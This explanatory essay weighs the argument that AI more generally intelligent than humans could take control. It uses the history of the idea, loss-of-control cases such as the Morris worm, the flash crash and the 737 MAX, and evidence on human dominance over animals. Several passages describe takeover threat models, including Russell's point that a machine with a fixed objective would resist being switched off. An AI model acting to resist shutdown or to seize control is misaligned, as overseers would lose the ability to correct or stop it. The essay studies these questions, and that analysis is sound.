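# Does human control of machines rest on general intelligence, and would artificial general intelligence end it?

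## What is the argument that human control rests on general intelligence?

The second species argument about artificial intelligence (AI) concludes that machines more intelligent than humans could displace them from control of the world, much as humans displaced other animals. Versions of it go back to the nineteenth century. The argument starts from ordinary cases in which people control things that surpass them in some way. A crane lifts more than any person can, but people can cut its power. A chess program plays better than any person can, as IBM's Deep Blue did when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but people can close the program. A gorilla would win a wrestling match against almost anyone, but people decide how much forest gorillas keep.

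Defenders of the argument attribute human control to general intelligence, the ability to learn, reason and plan across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. On this view, people have it, and cranes, chess programs and gorillas either lack it or have much less of it. Strength or skill at one difficult task cannot explain human control, because cranes and gorillas are stronger than people and chess programs are better at chess. If general intelligence is the right explanation, human control is only as secure as the human lead in it, and several companies are trying to build machines that would close the gap.

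### What counts as general intelligence

A narrow system is a machine or program that is competent, perhaps beyond any human, in only one field. Deep Blue could not play draughts until someone rewrote it. A person who has never seen draughts can read the rules and play a passable game the same afternoon, because people apply what they learned elsewhere to tasks nobody trained them for. The argument depends on this breadth, but critics often attack a weaker version that leaves it out. They object that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world, so superhuman AI is no worry either, although a calculator has no breadth at all. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) reports hearing this objection from AI researchers and thinks it hardly needs refuting.

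One well-known definition of "intelligence" would make the argument almost trivially true. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define it as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". If intelligence is success at achieving goals, the more intelligent party tends to get its way by definition, and no evidence about humans and gorillas is needed. In the comments on Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), a reader raised a similar worry and asked for a definition that leaves the link between being smart and doing well open to evidence. Ngo agreed that a definition in terms of mental processes would be more useful. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, comes close to this by treating intelligence as a loose cluster of abilities such as planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering,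 and expressly not as "achieving objectives". Under that definition, whether intelligence brings control is an empirical question.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, an AI system that matches capable humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about the exact definition. Psychologists who study mental tests have long had their own definition of general intelligence, but *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that the AI debate has largely ignored their work.

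*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It sets the bar at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The total score is based on ten equally weighted abilities from a standard theory of human cognition, including reasoning, working memory and the storage of new long-term memories. Physical skills are left out. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero on storing new long-term memories.

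Google DeepMind's researchers define levels that grade how well a system performs separately from the range of tasks it can handle. The AI researcher François Chollet measures how efficiently a system learns new tasks rather than how well it performs. Economic definitions depend on whether machines can replace human labour.

The same machine can count as AGI under one of these definitions and not under another. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on raw task performance. It failed under DeepMind's levels, the ten-ability test and Chollet's measure, and it could not be judged under the economic definitions without data on replaced workers. One person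 did all the scoring, and the systems have changed since, so the individual results deserve less trust than the general finding that the answer depends on the definition.

None of these definitions quite suits a question about control, because a single well-educated adult controls very little. Ability at the tasks that give people power matters more, and Carlsmith lists some of them: scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. A system could outdo the best humans at all of these and still fail the ten-ability test because of its poor memory, while another could pass the test and have no more influence than an average graduate. Russell's *If We Succeed* (2022) has a more fitting definition: general-purpose AI can quickly learn to perform at a high level wherever humans, "or collections of humans", can perform well. This fits better because governments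 and companies, which are collections of humans, hold most of the power that the argument is about.

Superintelligence is the usual word for a system that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Russell gives "agent" as the central technical concept of AI and defines it broadly as anything that perceives and acts, which includes a thermostat. The argument here uses a narrower sense, in which an agent is a system that makes and carries out plans in pursuit of an objective. A company is an agent of this kind in the world at large, while a chess program is one only within a game of chess.

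### Two senses of control

The statement that people control the crane, the chess program and the gorilla combines two kinds of control. Control of a system is the ability to direct, correct and stop a particular machine, and to keep that ability. A crane driver has it as long as the levers and the brake work. Control of outcomes is the ability to decide what happens to the world and to others in it. Humans have this kind of control over wild gorillas because they decide whether the forest stays, even though nobody directs where the gorillas eat or sleep. Russell defines power in nearly this second sense, as "the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of the objectives and actions of others".

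People can lose either kind of control and keep the other. When a crane's brake fails, the driver loses control of a system, but humanity's place in the world doesn't change. Conversely, if every machine on Earth had a working off switch but using the switches would end the food supply, people would control each system yet decide little.

The argument moves from control over outcomes to control over systems. Its evidence, the gorillas and the species that humans have wiped out, is about outcomes, while the machines in question are ones that people currently control as systems, with passwords and power switches. The two senses are connected because switching a machine off is itself an outcome. If a machine could beat people in contests over outcomes generally, it could beat them in the contest over its own switch. *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (AI Impacts, 2024) quotes the philosopher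 Nick Bostrom, who made this point in 2015 by asking why the chimpanzees had never flicked the off switch to humanity. His answer was that humans are an intelligent adversary, able to foresee threats and plan around them. The argument therefore assumes that the machine, like a human, has some reason to resist being switched off, which depends on its goals as well as its intelligence.

### The premises and their evidence

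With these terms fixed, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Humans hold control: they decide outcomes on Earth to a degree that no other animal or machine does, and they can direct and stop the machines they build.
2. They hold this control because of their general intelligence.
3. AGI would match humans in general intelligence, and later systems would exceed them.
4. So, unless something else preserves human control, humans would lose it to such machines.

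AI Impacts, a research group, gives a version of the argument that also concludes that the future "will lose most of its value". One could accept that humans would lose control and still dispute how bad the result would be.

The easiest part of the argument to check is that humans hold control, because we can observe it. Carlsmith cites Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider and the Bingham Canyon Mine as signs that humans control their environment far more than any other species does. When people and animals want the same land, people usually get it. Carlsmith also notes that this control has limits, but the argument requires only that humans have a large advantage.

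The reason for the advantage is much harder to establish, because it is a claim about causes and there is only one dominant species to study. Evidence can come from whether more intelligent animal species generally control less intelligent ones, and whether the same is true among people. The evidence from machines is ambiguous. Deep Blue lacked general intelligence, but it also lacked money, hands and any objective beyond the board. Its obedience would be equally expected whether control depends on general intelligence or on any of the other things it lacked.

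Whether machines will match and then exceed humans is an engineering question, and the evidence consists partly of test results and partly of an argument about physical limits. Carlsmith notes that neurons fire at most some hundreds of times a second, while a computer's clock can tick about two billion times a second, roughly ten million times as often. Signals in the brain travel at some hundreds of metres a second, and light in a cable is about a million times faster. A brain must fit in a skull and run on some 20 watts, whereas a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. These figures show that there is room above the human level, but not that anyone knows how to reach it, since greater speed does not correct a poor method.

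Russell also rejects the idea, implied by "match and then exceed", that intelligence lies on a single scale. Search engines have excellent memory but cannot plan, and chess programs are the reverse. He expects no single moment when AI passes human intelligence, because by the time a system is competent in every ability, it will already be far ahead in many. It would not have to lead in all of them, either. Russell pointed out in 2019 that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, but this has not helped them compete with us.

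The proviso "unless something else preserves human control" marks a gap in the conclusion. Even if general intelligence did raise humans above the other animals, something different could settle a contest between humans and their own machines, such as who holds the physical resources or whether the machines pursue anything that people would refuse them. Evidence on this step is scarce because nobody has yet shared the world with a machine that clearly exceeds people in general intelligence. The available evidence comes from weaker systems and from reasoning about how a stronger one would act.

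### From Butler to Ngo

The idea that machines would succeed humans is older than the idea that intelligence would let them do it. The English writer Samuel Butler published *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863) as a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. He argued that people were building their own successors "in the supremacy of the earth". Machines were gaining a self-acting power that "will be to them what intellect has been to the human race", and man would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man.

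Butler acknowledged that machines depended on people to feed them, mend them and build new ones. He thought supremacy would pass to machines anyway, as more and more people spent their lives tending them. No machine in the letter disobeys anyone, so Butler described people losing control over outcomes while keeping control of each machine.

Alan Turing, the founder of computer science, based the argument on thinking rather than self-acting power. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, he supposed that thinking machines were possible. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. Machine thinking "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", he said, and at some stage people would have to expect the machines to take control. He credited the idea to Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Turing also considered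 turning off the power at strategic moments, but Russell reads him as having little faith in it.

Turing gave little detail on how machines would get so far ahead, but the British mathematician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he described a machine good enough to design a better one, which would start an "explosion" of improvement. He thought this could lead to utopia or to extermination, depending on how the machines handled it, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. His better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined it as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, in a passage reprinted in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*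 (Connolly, Althaus and Skipper). Designing machines is one of those activities, so the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thus gave a reason to expect machines to exceed human intelligence soon after matching it, but he did not explain how to meet his condition about control.

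Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) based the argument on a comparison with other species. Earlier versions had relied on such a comparison only in Butler's example of the horse and dog. Other animals have stronger muscles and sharper claws, but humans have cleverer brains, and the fate of the gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Bostrom argued that the fate of humans would depend in the same way on a machine superintelligence. The comparison explicitly attributes human control over other species to intelligence, a claim that can be tested against biology and history. Bostrom also noted that humans have an advantage gorillas lacked, because people "get to make the first move".

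Russell's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016) makes the comparison in passing: gorillas that had accidentally created humans would probably regret it by now. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he named it the "gorilla problem", which he described, as quoted in a Cato Institute review, as the question of "whether humans can maintain their supremacy and autonomy" alongside much more intelligent machines. Besides the name, Russell contributed an account of why such a machine would get in people's way. A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, since it cannot achieve the objective once it is off.

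Ngo named the second species argument in 2020 and set out the four claims it needs: that people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, that these AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, that their goals will conflict with human ones, and that they would then gain control of humanity's future. Earlier versions often treated the first claim as if it established the other three. Ngo also explained more specifically that intelligence put humans in charge by letting them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. On his account, the danger comes from machines that become better than people at the specific tasks people rely on to keep control.

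A year later Carlsmith examined the chimpanzee version of the argument, in which chimpanzees would have been wise to think hard before building humans. He called it "suggestive, but far from airtight". In 2024, in a passage on the AI Impacts page, he repeated that the logic was very far from airtight and said that he liked it as an aid to intuition. He accepts a more modest claim, that intelligent agents are an extremely powerful force for changing the world and that people should be very cautious about creating agents much more intelligent than themselves. He based his own estimate of the danger on a different, longer argument, with premises about the incentives to build such systems, their objectives and the chances of correcting them. He put the probability that AI systems permanently disempower humanity by 2070, with catastrophic results, at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more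 than 10%.

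## Why do people control today's machines, whether strong, weak or expert in one field?

General intelligence is one of at least five explanations for why cranes, autopilots and chess programs do what people want. Each explanation picks out something about today's machines, or about people's position towards them:

1. Breadth: people can think about everything the machine cannot, including its plug.
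2. Goals: the machine pursues nothing that people would refuse it, so it is not an opponent.
3. Body: the machine's body is weak or absent, so it needs people for power, repairs and physical work.
4. Design: people built the machine and can look inside it to see what it will do.
5. Law: people own the machine, and courts and police back the owner.

The second species argument depends on breadth being the main reason. If the main reason is one of the others, people might still control a machine that gained general intelligence. A case can count against an explanation if people control a machine to which the explanation does not apply, or lose control of one to which it does.

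### Inside a chess engine

A chess engine is a program that chooses moves. Stockfish, a free one that runs on a phone, beats every human player. It stores a position as a short list of facts: where the pieces stand, whose turn it is, which special moves remain legal, and how close the game is to an automatic draw. From there it lists the legal moves. At the start of a game there are 20, and the opponent has 20 replies to each, which makes 400 possible sequences after one move by each side. The engine continues many moves deep and skips lines that cannot affect its choice. It gives the positions at the end of each line a score and works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move:

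V(s) = max over m in M(s) of −V(s′)

Here V(s) is the value of position s for the player about to move, M(s) is the set of legal moves, and s′ is the position after move m. The minus sign is there because what is good for one player is bad for the other. The engine plays the move with the highest value.

Suppose the user closes the program just as it is about to win. Closing the program is not a legal move in any position, so the search never includes it and it lowers no score. Apart from its settings, the only information the engine receives from outside the board is the time left on the clock, which determines how long it searches. A computer a thousand times faster would search further down the same tree of moves, which would still not include closing the program.

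In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that no human can predict a top chess engine's moves, since anyone who could would be able to beat it. But its range of behaviour is predictable because it only plays chess, so a user doesn't need to know which move it will make.

The engine has a goal on the board, just as Aguirre describes winning as the goal of a Go program, but like Deep Blue it has none beyond the board. A program can protect its power supply only if its calculations include the power supply, so an engine this narrow could not have that goal. A broader program could represent its own off switch and still have no goal of protecting it. Because a chess engine lacks both breadth and wider goals, its obedience, like Deep Blue's, doesn't show which absence explains it.

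Giving a chess engine a robot arm makes it physically dangerous, but its search still covers only chess moves, not its off switch. At a tournament in Moscow in July 2022, a chess-playing robot arm closed on its seven-year-old opponent's finger and broke it, and adults had to pull him free.

The design explanation is also weaker for chess engines than it first appears. Programmers wrote the scoring rules of older engines by hand, with a pawn worth one point and a queen about nine. Since 2020 Stockfish has used a neural network for scoring, a large set of numbers that automatic training adjusts until the results are good. Aguirre thinks people are not much better at reading such numbers than at finding thoughts by looking inside a brain. Engines became harder to read but stayed as easy to switch off, so control of them can't depend on detailed inspection.

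### Five machines compared

The table below applies the five explanations to the chess engine and four other machines. An autopilot steers an aircraft according to settings the pilots enter. A protein-folding model, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of building blocks. A humanoid robot has roughly human proportions, with arms and usually legs. "Yes" means the explanation is true of the machine and so could account for human control of it.

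| Machine | Breadth: do people think more widely? | Goals: does it lack goals beyond its task? | Body: does it need people physically? | Design: can people inspect it? | Law: does an owner have authority? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crane | Yes | Yes | Yes, for power and repair, though it is far stronger than they are | Yes, part by part | Yes |
| Aircraft autopilot | Yes | Yes, it follows the pilots' settings | Yes, though it can move the whole aircraft | Yes for engineers, less so for pilots | Yes |
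| Chess engine | Yes | Yes, it aims only to win the game | Yes, it usually has no body | Partly | Yes, for each copy |
| Protein-folding model | Yes | Yes, it returns a shape and stops | Yes, it has no body | Partly, because training set its numbers | Yes |
| Humanoid robot | Yes, though some use AI models with broad knowledge | Yes, people set its tasks | Yes, for charging, repair and often guidance | Partly | Yes |

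Most columns say "yes" all the way down, so the other machines leave much the same ambiguity as the chess engine.

The body column combines two possible explanations, weakness and dependence on people. The crane's strength counts against weakness, as does the autopilot's ability to move an airliner weighing hundreds of tonnes. Dependence remains a possible explanation, since every machine on the list needs people to supply its electricity or fuel and to replace its parts. The design column varies as well. An engineer can account for every bolt of a crane but cannot say what most of the individual numbers in AlphaFold do, yet people control the two equally well. People do understand AlphaFold's output, which is a set of coordinates for atoms, and somebody else decides whether to make a drug with them.

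Unlike the other four, law determines which people may control a machine. Ownership settles who may drive the crane, and the police can remove a passer-by who climbs into the cab. Law does not explain why the crane never drives itself away, because it works on machines through the people around them, by forbidding some to use a machine and ordering others to stop it. It is a real source of control for as long as people operate the machines or can reach them.

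### What machines still need from people

Physical dependence could weaken without any advance in general intelligence, because companies are building robots to do manual work. Machines already outdo people at some physical skills, such as drone racing, which Aguirre lists with chess, Go and poker among the fields where AI is superhuman. Manual work in general has proved much harder, because a robot has to deal with objects and rooms that nobody arranged for it.

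Humanoid robots made progress in 2025 but still needed people's help. Figure, an American robot maker, reported that its humanoids had spent months loading sheet-metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina. The work was useful, but it was one repeated task at a station that people had set up. In April, a humanoid named Tiangong Ultra completed a half marathon in Beijing in about two hours and forty minutes. People ran alongside it and changed its batteries three times, and most of the other robots in the race did not finish. In October, 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 household robot. For chores NEO had not learned, the company offered to have an employee steer it remotely while watching through its cameras.

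Robots are improving quickly, so their slow times and clumsy hands in 2025 are poor evidence of what the best robots of late 2026 can do. The help they need from people is more informative, because even a faster robot that changes its own batteries still needs people and a factory to make them.

AI programs without bodies depend on people in the same way, though less directly. In 2026 people still build and repair the data centres, chip factories and power grids that AI needs. The machines that print the most advanced chips come from one Dutch company, ASML, and each has more than 100,000 parts. If all the technicians stopped working, today's AI systems would stop as parts failed and fuel ran out. No AI system could yet replace these workers, however well it reasoned.

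Still, a machine's dependence on people gives them control only if they can bear the consequences of withholding what it needs. A crane driver can cut the power and lose an afternoon's work, but a pilot cannot safely shut down an aircraft at 10,000 metres. A program also doesn't need its own body or power station if it can run on computers that people maintain for other reasons.

### When narrow systems escaped control

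On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself between computers on the internet. The Morris worm exploited flaws in two common programs, one that delivered mail and one that looked up information about users. It also guessed passwords and used a feature that let people move between trusted computers without typing one. The US government's audit office, GAO (1989), dated the first reports to nine that evening. By early the next morning the worm had infected thousands of machines, including some at NASA, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory.

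Morris had programmed each copy to check whether the worm was already running on a computer, but he let one in seven keep running even if it was. The copies piled up until the computers became extremely slow. He and a friend then sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the clogged network delayed the message until it was too late to help.

People could disconnect their sites from the internet, and many did. This protected the sites in the short run, but GAO found that it also made it harder to pass on news of the fixes. Some staff in charge of the computers did not understand what was attacking them, and nobody was responsible for the internet as a whole. Programmers at the University of California, Berkeley, had posted repairs for both flaws by late 3 November, and by the next evening most sites were clear.

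The worm caused about two days of lost computing and staff time. Newspapers reported 6,000 infected computers, a figure reportedly extrapolated to the whole internet from an estimate that the worm had reached 10% of MIT's machines. A Harvard researcher who questioned users thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate and estimated the cost at $100,000 to $10 million. The worm erased no files, but computer experts told GAO that with small changes it could have done so, or could have stayed hidden for weeks while altering data. The damage was therefore mild more because of how Morris wrote the program than because of any limit on narrow systems.

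The flash crash of 6 May 2010 was much faster. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the official account by US regulators in *The Flash Crash*. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose value tracked the American stock market. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Heavier trading therefore made it sell faster, even if a falling market was causing the heavier trading.

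Within 13 minutes it had sold about 35,000 contracts, and less than 1% of the morning's standing orders to buy remained. The fall spread to ordinary shares. Schapiro (2010), the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, told the US Senate two weeks later in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* that the Dow Jones index had lost 573 points in five minutes. It was then about 9% below the previous day's close, not enough to trigger the market-wide halt then in place. One share that had opened above $40 sold for a cent.

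At 2:45 and 28 seconds an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices there steadied when trading resumed. By 3:08 most prices were close to where they had started. No person stepped in to stop the fall, but engineers had built the safeguard in advance, and that evening exchange officials agreed to cancel trades in 326 securities at prices 60% or more away from those at 2:40. Sales at half price fell short of that threshold, so those sellers kept their losses. Within two weeks the exchanges had proposed a five-minute pause in trading any large company's shares if the price moved more than 10% in five minutes.

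The crash is a problem for the design explanation, because people had written the selling program and its rule fits in a sentence. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the most active high-speed traders traded in the same pattern during the fall as on the three days before. Those traders and the other short-term dealers together never held more than about 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. No program had to malfunction, and someone could have inspected each one separately without foreseeing what they would do together. In a later LSE blog post, the same economists noted that the crash had looked like an isolated event until a "Flash Rally" hit the market for US government bonds in October 2014.

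Pilots lost control of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, which had software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) that could push the nose down by adjusting the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When that sensor gave a false reading, the software pushed the nose down, and it did so again after the pilots corrected it. A Lion Air flight crashed about twelve minutes after take-off in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed about six minutes after take-off in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Nearly One Year After Launching Its Boeing 737 MAX Investigation* (2020).

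The 737 Max had an off switch too. The evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, turned off the motor that moved the tail, and landed safely. The next crew did not turn it off. The Ethiopian crew did, but at their speed they could not move the tail by hand, and when the motor had power again the software pushed the nose down once more. Business Jet Traveler reported that congressional investigators criticised Boeing's assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond. The investigators also found that Boeing had withheld crucial information about MCAS while relying on pilots to handle its failures, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. People could inspect the design, but the pilots who needed to understand it within seconds had not had the chance.

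Regulators regained control by grounding the aircraft worldwide in March 2019. In the United States the grounding lasted about twenty months, until Boeing had changed the software so that it compared two sensors, acted only once for each high reading, and never overpowered the pilots' controls. Insurance Journal's *House Report Slams FAA, Boeing for ‘Horrific Culmination’ of Failures* (2020) reported that the majority staff of the House committee blamed Boeing's engineers and managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the regulator.

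### Which explanations the cases can tell apart

The worm, the selling program and MCAS had no general intelligence and no goals beyond their tasks. They ran on equipment that people had built, owned and powered. All five explanations applied to them, at least in part, but people still lost control for minutes or days. So none of the five guarantees control at every moment. The traders lost control because events moved too fast for them, and the pilots lost it for the same reason combined with bad design. The worm's spread kept system managers from controlling it, although each could have switched off their own computers.

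How people recovered from these failures is better evidence that control depends on broad intelligence. Programmers analyzed an unfamiliar program and wrote code to stop it in about a day. Officials decided which trades to undo, and investigators traced two plane crashes to one sensor and a set of bad assumptions. None of them had trained for that exact problem. The automatic trading pause in Chicago is a partial exception, but people had foreseen that markets might need one.

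The people doing the repairs also had the advantage that the systems didn't resist. The worm did not rewrite itself to get around the Berkeley patches, and MCAS could not oppose the grounding order. According to the breadth explanation, these systems couldn't respond because they represented nothing outside their tasks, while the goals explanation holds that they had no reason to respond. Both explanations are true of the worm, so we can't tell from its case which matters more.

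The cases count against some explanations of human control. People control AlphaFold without being able to read its inner workings, so that ability is not necessary for control, and the flash crash suggests that it is not sufficient. Law decides which people are in charge, and it helped with two of the three recoveries, through the exchanges' rules and the grounding order. It did not slow the worm, although a court convicted Morris in 1990. Machines' physical dependence on people remains a possible explanation, because no machine has yet done without human labour.

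That leaves breadth, goals and independence, which here means acting without human approval. Most of today's machines lack all three, so our control of them doesn't show which lack matters. A few have one of the three. A driverless taxi makes its own decisions in traffic for hours, but its operator can recall the fleet, so independence within one field does not end control. A chatbot that only answers questions has considerable breadth, but its user can close the window. *Keep the Future Human* argues that the combination matters, and that autonomy, generality and intelligence together make humans so effective. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from humans, because machines that combine the three even partly are very recent. Other animals, such as gorillas and wolves, act independently, pursue their own ends and feed themselves without human help, so a lack of goals or a need for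 human upkeep can't explain people's power over them.

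## Did humans come to dominate other animals because they are more intelligent?

The second species argument's main evidence that general intelligence gives control of outcomes is human dominance over other animals. Among mammals, this dominance is visible in total weight. *The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues, 2023) estimates that all wild land mammals together weigh about 20 million tonnes, or roughly 3 kg for each person alive. Domestic dogs weigh about the same in total. Wild sea mammals, mostly whales, weigh about 40 million tonnes, humans about 390 million, and their livestock about 630 million.

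The figure for wild land mammals is rough. The researchers found population counts for 392 species, which made up a little over half of the total weight, and used a statistical model to estimate the rest. Their uncertainty range is 13 to 38 million tonnes. Santini and colleagues used local population densities instead and estimated 55 million tonnes for only 158 species. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, rejected that result as unreasonably high because ten species accounted for about 85% of it. But even 55 million tonnes is less than a tenth of the weight of livestock.

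Much of this imbalance is recent. In the 1850s, wild mammals on land and at sea weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as humans and their domesticated mammals combined, according to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025). Humans and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. The total weight of wild mammals has dropped by about 70%, according to Weizmann USA, which raises money for the institute behind the research.

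Both species of gorilla are critically endangered. Hunting and the loss of forest are among the main causes. In the Virunga mountains of central Africa, the number of mountain gorillas fell to about 250 in 1981. It has since more than doubled, largely because people pay rangers and vets to protect them.

People affected other large animals long before they kept livestock. More than 178 species of large mammal died out during the last ice age and its aftermath, according to Our World in Data (Ritchie, 2021). Greenspoon and colleagues regard human activity as the main cause of mammal extinctions since then. The timing supports this, because large animals tended to disappear after people arrived, even though people reached Australia tens of thousands of years before South America. The climate was changing too, and researchers still disagree about how much it contributed. The evidence is clearer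 in New Zealand, where moa, giant flightless birds, had survived earlier climate changes but vanished within about two centuries of the first settlers' arrival around 1300.

### Reasoning or culture

Researchers disagree about what gave humans this power. In 1987 the anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore proposed that humans occupy a "cognitive niche", meaning that they live by working out how things around them behave. The psychologist Steven Pinker developed the idea in *The Cognitive Niche* (2010). Nearly everything an animal eats is part of another living thing, so prey evolve defences such as speed, armour and poison, and predators evolve better weapons in response. These changes take many generations, but a person can invent a trap, or a way to remove a plant's poison, within a lifetime. Prey can adapt only by evolving, so humans are always ahead.

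Pinker gives the example of armadillo hunting among the Yanomamö, a people of the Amazon. The hunters recognize an active burrow by the insects that gather over its entrance. They burn material from termite nests at the entrance because it gives off thick smoke, and they seal the other exits when smoke comes out of them. On one hunt, after they had dug several holes and found nothing, one man tied a knot in a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it while the others listened at the surface for the knot. They dug where they heard it and found the armadillo.

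The hunters learned some of that method from earlier generations and improvised the rest. Pinker credits reasoning together with language and cooperation between unrelated people, and argues that each makes the others more valuable. For example, a clever trap is more useful to someone who can explain it to a hunting party.

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich argue in *The cultural niche* (2011) that this still gives individual reasoning too much credit. They accept that the average human is probably better than the average chimpanzee at planning and at reasoning about causes, but attribute human success mainly to cumulative culture. People pass on knowledge and tools and improve them over generations, beyond what one person could invent. Henrich expanded the case in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015).

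Their example of this is a small keel that the Inuit of West Greenland fitted to their kayaks. Hunters wanted to use guns at sea, but their kayaks drifted off course while they took aim. In 1824 a respected hunter, Jens Reimer, fixed a wooden plate to the stern in imitation of a ship's rudder. It worked badly, but younger hunters copied it, making even cruder versions that they hid below the waterline out of embarrassment. The hidden plates turned out to keep the kayak steady, and over the next fifty years hunters refined them into the modern form, which nobody had worked out in advance.

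Copying doesn't strengthen a group merely because it is cheaper than working things out. Boyd and colleagues explain why with an evolutionary model, which a little algebra makes clearer. Suppose that behaviour suited to present conditions is worth b, and that working it out alone costs c. Someone who does so gains b − c. A copier avoids the cost but gets suitable behaviour only with probability p, and so gains p × b on average. While copiers are rare, they mostly copy people who learned from the world directly, so p is high and copying spreads. Later, copiers copy other copiers, whose information may be out of date, and p falls. Copying stops spreading when

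p × b = b − c

By then everyone gains b − c, the same as before anyone copied. Copying makes the whole group more successful only if it also improves the knowledge available to copy. For example, each generation can start from the best bow its parents made and improve it slightly, which is easier than designing a good bow from nothing.

### Explorers who starved where others lived well

King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, has average winter temperatures between −25 °C and −35 °C. The Netsilik, an Inuit people, have lived there for almost a thousand years. They wore layers of caribou skin and built snow houses that could reach 10 to 20 °C inside. They had no trees to burn, so they heated the houses with seal fat in stone lamps. They caught the seals by waiting at breathing holes in the ice.

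The British explorer Sir John Franklin set out for the region in 1845 with two ships, three years' food and an extensive library. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island. When food ran short, the crew left the ships and tried to escape on foot. They all died of starvation and scurvy, and lead in their tinned food may have contributed. Boyd and colleagues point out that the men were as intelligent as the Netsilik and had two years to learn how to live there. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He asked the Netsilik to teach him how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his whole crew survived.

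The comparison isn't entirely fair to Franklin's crew, because more than a hundred men, some of them ill, needed far more food than a small Netsilik hunting group. Even good hunters might have failed to feed them all. A case from north-west Greenland avoids this problem because it concerns one people in one place. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed many of the older and more knowledgeable Polar Inuit, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. The survivors remembered kayaks, fish spears and bows, but could not make them. They went without these tools for about forty years, and their numbers fell. Around 1862 Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and showed them how to make the tools, which the Polar Inuit took up at once.

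These cases show that an intelligent person without inherited knowledge may be unable to survive, let alone control anything. They cannot show that intelligence is unimportant, because everyone in them was human. Franklin's men and the Netsilik were about equally intelligent, so only a difference in knowledge could explain why they fared differently. Testing the effect of intelligence requires a comparison between species.

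### Apes and toddlers

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half, who had not yet started school or learned to read. The apes were 3 to 21 years old and the tests took five hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Cultural intelligence’ gives toddlers advantage over chimps*.

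Some tests were physical and covered space, quantities, and cause and effect. The others were social and covered learning from a demonstration, communicating, and understanding what someone else sees or intends. If humans simply had more general intelligence than apes, the children should have done better at both. The average shares of correct answers were:

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
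|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tests | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social tests | 74% | 36% | 33% |

The children did no better than the chimpanzees at the physical tests and about twice as well at the social ones. *Higher social skills are distinctly human, toddler and ape study reveals* (2007) describes one task in which the experimenter showed how to get a reward out of a tube. The children copied the method, while the apes bit the tube and tried to break it.

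In other experiments, which Boyd and colleagues discuss, an adult opened a puzzle box using some plainly unnecessary steps. Children copied every step, while chimpanzees mostly skipped the unnecessary ones. Copying everything preserves methods whose purpose is hard to see, even though the chimpanzees' more efficient approach looks more intelligent. In Fiji, for example, pregnant women follow the same taboos against eating fish species that can carry dangerous toxins, but give quite different reasons for them.

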